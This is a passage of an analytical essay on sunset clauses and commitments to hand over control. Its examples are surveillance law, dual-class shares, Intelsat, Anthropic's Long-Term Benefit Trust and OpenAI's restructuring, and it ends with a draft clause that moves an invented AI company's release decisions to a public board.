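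During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead of using section 37. That law let a minister extend the declaration a month at a time without asking parliament, and the state of disaster lasted from March 2020 until April 2022. The government may well have had good reasons to prefer this milder regime, which does not let it suspend constitutional rights. Still, a holder of power who finds one way of renewing it too difficult will look for another. Similarly, in June 2026 two US Senate committee chairmen asked the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap that section 702 would leave.

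### A date at the wrong moment

A sunset date is set before anyone knows what will be happening when it arrives. Section 702 came up for renewal while the United States was fighting in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026) reports that Trump cited the operations there when he asked for another eighteen months. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme. Himes asked why anyone would "roll the dice" on a matter of life and death.

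The orders that stayed in force after the law lapsed eased much of this worry. A power that winds down over nine months gives everybody time to react if the expiry date turns out to be a bad one. But a long wind-down also removes the pressure to settle anything, and six months after the lapse Congress still hadn't decided what to do. A single short extension, which somebody other than the holder of the power has to grant, might work better.

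Fixed dates also reward stalling by either side. People who want a power renewed unchanged can wait until the last week, then offer a choice between a clean renewal and a lapse. In November 2026 they could also push for a vote before January, when Democrats who favoured more reform were due to take their seats. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes how the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were trying to restore section 702 before then. One plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. A holder's allies can avoid much of the scrutiny that the date was supposed to bring by choosing which legislature votes and what else is in the bill.

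Opponents of a power can also stall, because a lapse suits them. In 2020 a majority in each chamber wanted to renew the PATRIOT Act powers in some form, but the powers lapsed. Opponents don't always want a lapse, though, because once the power is gone they have nothing left to trade for reform. When the Senate approved the ten-day extension in April 2026, Ron Wyden, a fierce critic of the law, let it through. He said the extension made reform more likely and expiry made it less likely, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026).

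Stalling by opponents seems the lesser danger when the holder of power owes a reform. If the king and the assembly can't agree, one side loses from the deadlock, and without a sunset clause it is always the assembly. This argument fails where a lapse would destroy public law altogether, as Kant feared. In that case, the designers should decide what happens after a lapse before they set the date.

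### Founders' shares

Companies use sunset clauses too. When a technology company sells shares to the public, its founders often keep a special class of shares with ten or more votes each, which lets them control the company after they have sold most of it. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that a founder with a long view needs protection from impatient investors. Some companies set a date for the extra votes to end. Groupon, an online discount business, went public in 2011 with founders' shares that carried 150 votes each, and in October 2016 these became ordinary shares, as its charter required. Meta has no such date for the shares that give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of its votes.

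The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that the case for a founder's control weakens over time, because markets change, founders become less effective, and their stake in the company often shrinks. They proposed that a founder's extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder agree to extend them. This keeps the person who holds power out of the renewal vote, which neither the American nor the Israeli emergency law does.

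There is some evidence that investors value an expiry date on unequal voting rights. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared more than 150 companies with such rights. Those with and without an expiry date had similar valuations around the time they went public. Seven or more years later, companies whose founders could keep control forever traded at a marked discount to those with an expiry date. The discount may partly reflect the kind of founder who agrees to a date, and few companies in the sample had been public that long.

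A share price, though, measures what control is worth to investors, not to the public. If a founder's extra votes at an AI company lapsed, power would pass to the other shareholders, who might want faster releases and less spending on safety. The clause would stop a founder from keeping control indefinitely, but it would not give people outside the company any say.

### Intelsat and expiry dates for AI

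International projects have also used temporary terms. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under an interim agreement in 1964. The United States had nearly all the technology and was in a hurry. It got 60.1% of the votes, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, and an American company managed the system. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, the Europeans accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. Everybody expected the American lead to shrink, which would put the Europeans in a stronger position later. The Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

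The *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) required a report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The governments were to aim for a new agreement by the start of 1970. But the 1964 agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so it had no sunset clause in the strict sense, and the American majority would have continued if the talks had failed.

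The talks succeeded three years late. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and moved management to Intelsat itself over the following years. A powerful country therefore gave up control on terms it had promised before it knew exactly what it would lose. But the United States also had its own reasons to agree, since it wanted allies in the Cold War and its lead was shrinking. Forethought concedes that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be much less willing to make the same bargain.

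Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty, offered as work in progress. A group of democracies would build AGI together and ban large rival projects on their own territory. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and major decisions would need both two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. These terms would be interim, with permanent ones to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The fixed date is useful because it would apply even if a committee of experts argued for years about whether AGI had arrived.

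The draft copies Intelsat's strengths but also its weakness, which is that nothing happens if the deadline for agreeing permanent terms is missed. Amending the treaty is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, can block any amendment. If permanent terms took that form, it could keep its interim majority by refusing every proposal. A clause that automatically cut the American share, say to 40%, on the day the talks were due to finish could fix this. The United States would then have the most to lose from missing the deadline, and so the most reason to reach an agreement before it.

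Few other proposals put an expiry date on anyone's control of AI. Some proposals instead put one on AI companies' freedom from regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 to 1. That September Senator Ted Cruz proposed two-year exemptions from federal rules for AI companies, renewable for up to ten years in all. Ten years is a long time in this field, where Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research twice between April and July 2026.

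The licences that Bengio wants for AI developers could expire much sooner. A licence might let a company decide on its own releases for one year. If the regulator didn't renew it, the company could keep running models already in use, but an outside board would have to approve each new one. The board would need staff and access from the first day of the licence. Otherwise the regulator would renew every time, as an assembly with no courts would. The company would also have to report what it had predicted a year earlier about its safeguards and its rivals.

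A shared date would also help answer the argument from competition. Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, each refused an outside board for as long as the other did. If both licences lapse on the same day, neither has to go first, and a company that wants to keep sole control has to explain why it needs an advantage over a rival that is losing the same power. A shared date doesn't help when the competitor is in a country that issues no licences. The regulator could then grant an extension, but only for as long as the company can show, at each renewal, that the foreign rival is close and that the board's reviews would let it catch up.

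## Commitments to hand over control

A sunset clause sets when a power ends, and a handover commitment also names who receives it. Suppose the king promises to hand over his courts in the small state to that state's own high court on the first day of the eighth year. Whether anyone should rely on that promise depends on four things.

A commitment to hand over control needs a recipient that can take over. If a king promises power "to the people", he can wait until they agree on who speaks for them. The commitment also needs a date, or a triggering event that he can't delay. The Kuomintang could delay its own handover by being slow with its census. Somebody must be able to make the king comply, or he can refuse, as South Africa did when the International Court told it to leave Namibia. He must also be unable to cancel the promise himself, because, as Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, whoever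 can bind can also release, so a man bound only to himself is not bound. Hobbes was arguing that sovereigns stand above their own laws, but his reasoning applies equally to a company's promises to itself, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause.

The ban on cancelling makes a promise hard to correct if the recipient turns out badly. Anthropic faced this problem when it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is probably the most serious attempt by an AI company to bind itself to give up some control.

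### A majority within four years

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. That power would grow in steps, and the trustees would "in any event" elect a majority of the board within four years.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement, describes the steps. The trustees would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step would come when a certain time had passed or the company had raised a certain amount of money. This trigger is well made, because Anthropic could delay a funding milestone only by raising less of the money it badly needed, and the date would arrive anyway. Money raised is also a fair rough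 measure of how powerful an AI company has become.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not handing over the majority at once. The structure was an experiment, and a gradual start would let the company correct mistakes. Anthropic also thought that a young company works best with few people in charge, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. A ruler could give similar reasons for delaying reform in a province that isn't ripe for it, but Anthropic set a deadline, which most governments that made this argument never did.

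In April 2026, more than a year before the deadline, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board, which by then had seven seats. The next month one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. The trust therefore went without a majority for at least four months, although it had the right to one. The company was not to blame, since only the trustees could fill the seat, which shows that a handover can lapse because the recipient is slow to act.

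Anthropic gave the trustees the power to elect directors, who choose the chief executive. The chief executive decides with one colleague whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions. The trustees get advance notice of some major actions and may ask for information, though Morley and colleagues mention that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. The trustees have real power, but it is slow to use, because a trustee who objects to a release has to persuade directors to overrule or replace the chief executive, and a release takes only an afternoon.

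### Trustees are not the public

Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors appoint new directors.

By October 2026 only one of the original five trustees, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still on the trust. Anthropic presented Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, as the trust's own choice, and the other newcomers include a physicist and the head of a national security think tank. The company's influence over who sits on the trust may well fade as each generation of trustees picks the next, unless trustees come to see the company as a future employer. In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who had joined the trust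 that year, left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that his departure reduced the trust to three members and that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That pay is modest beside a stake in the company, but it is still a reason to want another term.

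Even if the trustees were perfectly independent, the public would not be in control, because nobody outside the trust can vote for them and nobody affected by Anthropic's models can remove them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls their selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Gentz made nearly the same complaint about Kant's ruler.

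The public can't go to court over the trust either. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. This one instead has a purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Morley and colleagues, only the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough may enforce the trust. The trustees can presumably sue if the company ignores their votes, since its charter gives them the power to elect directors. But if the trustees stop doing their job, only the company and those shareholders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, can sue.

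Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that it owes "the public an honest accounting". An annual account with commentary from the trustees is worth having, but it is much less than a share in decisions. The trust moves some control from the founders to a group that the founders' board initially picked. This may make the company safer without settling what it owes to everyone else.

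### The override

In case its experiment failed, Anthropic let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust's power grows, because the company expected to have more experience by then and more at stake. Ackerman's escalator makes an emergency harder to extend each time, while Anthropic's rule makes a handover harder to undo over time, so both increasingly favour the people who don't hold power.

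Critics thought the override might leave the trust with no power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the size of the majorities an override requires. If a few large investors such as Amazon and Google held enough votes, they could abolish the trust whenever they disliked its decisions. Trustees who know that shareholders can remove their powers may also avoid provoking them, which could make a vote unnecessary. The post also argued that Anthropic would surely have published the trust agreement if the details had made the trust look strong.

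That last inference was reasonable, since a percentage is easy to publish. Anthropic eventually published the agreement, but only when it had to file papers for its share sale. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the exhibits. For three years, outsiders could not check how strong the promise was. Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) still called the trust opaque.

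The worry about Amazon and Google looks weaker now, because the class of shares that Anthropic issues mainly to such partners has no votes except where the law requires them. The critics' general point still holds, but the trustees now have most reason to fear displeasing the founders.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, describes two unusual shares. The trust's share elects and removes directors who together make up "a majority of the authorized members" of the board, and generally has no vote on anything else. Because the majority is of authorized members, an empty seat counts as one of the trust's. The other share, Class F, belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on whatever shareholders decide in general, including the election of all the other directors.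 Neither share gives its owner any of the profits.

On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million ordinary shares at $83 each. Ordinary shareholders together hold 49.9% of the general votes, so they can't outvote the founders if the founders agree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that if most of the founders can't agree, their votes split the same way as the public's.

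Before the sale, common shareholders elected two directors, both Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The founders' share now lets them decide all three. They gained this power in the same year that the trust got its promised majority. They took it from investors, not from the trustees, but Kant's permission to delay doesn't cover acquiring new power.

The founders have a decent defence of the special share. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to Weinberg and Pau, so without the share, outside investors would elect three of the seven directors and might press for faster releases. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes Anthropic's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but the seven founders' judgment could decline while the mission still needs protecting.

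The founders' share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. But the founders largely control when that happens, and it could be decades away. A fixed term that unaffiliated shareholders could renew, as Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed for other companies, would have been a much firmer limit.

The new share also changes who can undo the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees have a separate class of shares that votes only on limited matters, and Rijo notes that they lose these shares if they go to work for a competitor. Requiring the founders to get the employees' agreement is better than letting them act alone. But the founders and employees together are very nearly the company, so a promise they can cancel comes close to one the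 company can release itself from, which Hobbes thought was no promise.

The only comparable case suggests that employees would not side with Anthropic's trustees against a popular founder. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so employees might behave differently if directors dismissed someone over a dangerous model. Even so, Anthropic's trustees will remember that employees and investors can force a board to reverse its decision.

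Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If he is right, their departure will trigger the real handover.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI once proposed a much better recipient of control. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that the organisation was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governing board. He explained that if he weren't involved himself, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. But he gave no date or voting method and named nobody with the right to insist on an election, and none has taken place.

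In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. That is quite precise for a promise of this kind. It would also have eased the race, because if two companies both kept such a promise, one would stop competing and help the other.

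OpenAI judges every condition of its charter promise: whether a rival is safety-conscious, whether the rival's values are right and how likely it is to succeed. This weakens the promise because rivals rarely think well of each other's safety, and a company that believes it is the most careful in the field will never find a project that qualifies. The promise would have been stronger if OpenAI had asked an outside panel to decide when a rival qualified.

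OpenAI's most binding arrangement came from state law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and US state attorneys general supervise charities and can sue them on the public's behalf. To turn its business into a more ordinary company, OpenAI therefore had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Early plans would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

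The restructuring took effect that October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company but appoints and removes every director, as Stokel-Walker describes. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees cannot directly veto a release.

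Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, however, and would have to overrule themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals but says of those directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two people are meant to be less exposed. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote. (Christiano was also one of the first trustees at Anthropic, so the pool of people whom these companies trust to watch them is evidently small.)

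| Promise | Recipient | Date or trigger | Who can enforce it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's remark, 2016 | Representatives elected around the world | None | Nobody | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safer rival close to success | OpenAI's view of the rival | Nobody obvious | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | The foundation's board | Already in force | Two attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorneys general allow it |
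| Anthropic's trust, 2023 | Five trustees | Funding milestones, or four years at most | The company, some shareholders and probably the trustees | A large majority of shareholders |

Anthropic made the better promise about timing, but OpenAI has better enforcers in the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who are elected and have no stake in the company. They have authority over OpenAI only because its founders started it as a charity, long before anyone knew what it would be worth, and people who hold power are most willing to accept an outside enforcer while that power still looks small.

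Attorneys general are imperfect guardians, though. They answer to the voters of one state, have many other duties and may want to keep the company's jobs and taxes there. In 2025 both accepted a restructuring that gave investors far more than OpenAI's original terms had allowed. They protected the nonprofit's control over the company, but they had no mandate to ask for the worldwide vote that Altman once had in mind.

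### A clause that combines the triggers

Alder, the invented company that would accept an outside board only if its rival did, could make a stronger promise by combining the best parts of these arrangements. Its clause might read as follows.

1. From the day of transfer, Alder may not release a model stronger than its existing ones without the consent of a public board, whose members the legislature appoints. Alder keeps its model files and runs the rest of its business.
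2. The transfer takes place on 1 January 2030, or ninety days after an independent evaluator finds that one of Alder's models has crossed a stated capability threshold, whichever comes first. The board chooses and pays the evaluator.
3. The board has staff and access inside Alder from the day of signing. Until the transfer, it publishes a trial verdict on every release.
4. Only the legislature may postpone the transfer, by six months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, the next 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.
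5. After the transfer, the board has thirty days to decide on each model. If it misses the deadline, doesn't exist or breaks the conditions in its founding law, a panel of public AI safety institutes from several countries decides instead. The power never returns to Alder.
6. The clause is part of Alder's charter and of its licence. The attorney general may sue to enforce it, and Alder may not amend it without the consent of 80% of the legislature.

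The date and the threshold each cover a case the other misses. If the transfer depended only on the date, Alder could build an extraordinarily capable model in 2027 and answer to nobody about it for more than two years. A threshold alone could postpone the transfer forever if a model stayed just below it or an evaluator missed a crossing. With both, a missed crossing delays the transfer until 2030 at the latest, unless the legislature votes for more time. If the legislature extends as often as it can, 21 members out of a hundred will be able to force the transfer from July 2031.

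The fallback recipient also removes an excuse for Alder to keep control. If power returned to Alder whenever the board was unable to act, Alder's friends in the legislature could keep Alder in control by never appointing anyone to the board. Under this clause, leaving the board empty would give the decision to the foreign institutes, which Alder's friends would probably like even less than letting the board decide.

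### A handover that comes too early

Suppose the evaluator reports a crossing in the spring of 2027, when the board has half its staff and has given only two trial verdicts. Belgium's exit from the Congo is the obvious warning. But the board would receive one power, to refuse a release, and Alder's engineers would still run everything else, so a weak board wouldn't leave anyone without working institutions. If it approved a model that it should have stopped, the public would mostly be where it would have been without a board, since Alder wanted to release the model anyway. (People might still take more risks with a model because a public body had approved it.)

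An inexperienced board is more likely to refuse too much than to approve too much, and refusing too much also harms people. A model that finds security flaws helps no one while it stays in the laboratory. If the board is clearly not ready, a simple majority of legislators can give it another six months. Alder can request this extension but can't grant it.

The evaluator may also be wrong about whether the threshold has been crossed. This is a serious possibility, because Anthropic and METR could look at the same confidential data and not be sure. A false alarm would bring the transfer forward by less than three years, because it was due in 2030 anyway. That seems tolerable, and it makes the exact wording of the threshold much less important than in a policy that depends entirely on that wording.

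### A recipient that can't be trusted

Suppose instead that by 2030 a president's allies have filled the board with loyalists who want to use Alder's models for the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. The clause doesn't let the board order Alder to build or sell anything, but the board could still veto every release until Alder signed the surveillance contract.

The remedy is to let a court suspend the board for breaking the conditions in its founding law, such as a rule that it may refuse a model only for stated safety reasons. Alder may bring the complaint but, unlike Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, it doesn't judge for itself whether the recipient is fit. While the board is suspended, the foreign institutes decide.

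This works only if the courts are still independent, and a government strong enough to capture the board may capture them next. It might also forbid a foreign panel to have any say over an American company. The clause would then fail, and the best remaining outcome is that it fails publicly, so that people can see that the board was suspended and the law was broken. A company that resisted such a government might be right to do so, but it would be acting on its conscience, without permission from the clause. This risk is a reason to spread the power to refuse among several bodies rather than leave it with Alder, because a government that can capture a board and a court can also put pressure on one chief executive.

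### A rival that doesn't reciprocate

The clause makes no exception for rivals, so Alder's transfer is not suspended if Birch signs nothing. If the transfer had to wait until Birch accepted the same terms, Birch could delay it forever, and Alder might not mind. Alder can cite Birch when it asks the legislature for more time, but it has to convince a larger majority on each of the next three occasions.

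It also limits how far Alder can fall behind. In the earlier example, accepting a board alone was worth 0 to Alder, because reviews of unknown length would let Birch overtake it. A thirty-day review delays each release by about a month, and the delays don't accumulate, because Alder's engineers can work on the next model in the meantime. Suppose that accepting alone is now worth 1.5, still less than the 2 Alder would get if both companies kept sole control. If Birch accepts with probability *p*, accepting is worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) to Alder, and refusing is worth 2 + *p*, as before. Accepting is now the better choice if *p* is more than one-third, rather than two-thirds, so Alder can accept with less confidence that Birch will too.

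If Birch is in the same country, the legislature can write the clause into both licences. If Birch is abroad, Alder's only protection is the thirty-day limit and the extensions, which may not be enough in a race where a month decides the outcome. Nobody knows whether such a race will happen. Companies have an obvious interest in saying that it will, so the clause lets legislators decide whether the month matters.

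A shorter review doesn't help if Alder prefers sole control, as in the version of the example where holding on after Birch had given way was worth 5. Alder still does better by refusing, whatever Birch does, so a company like that won't sign voluntarily however the clause is drafted. The legislature would have to make the clause a condition of the company's licence, preferably while it still has more bargaining power than the company.
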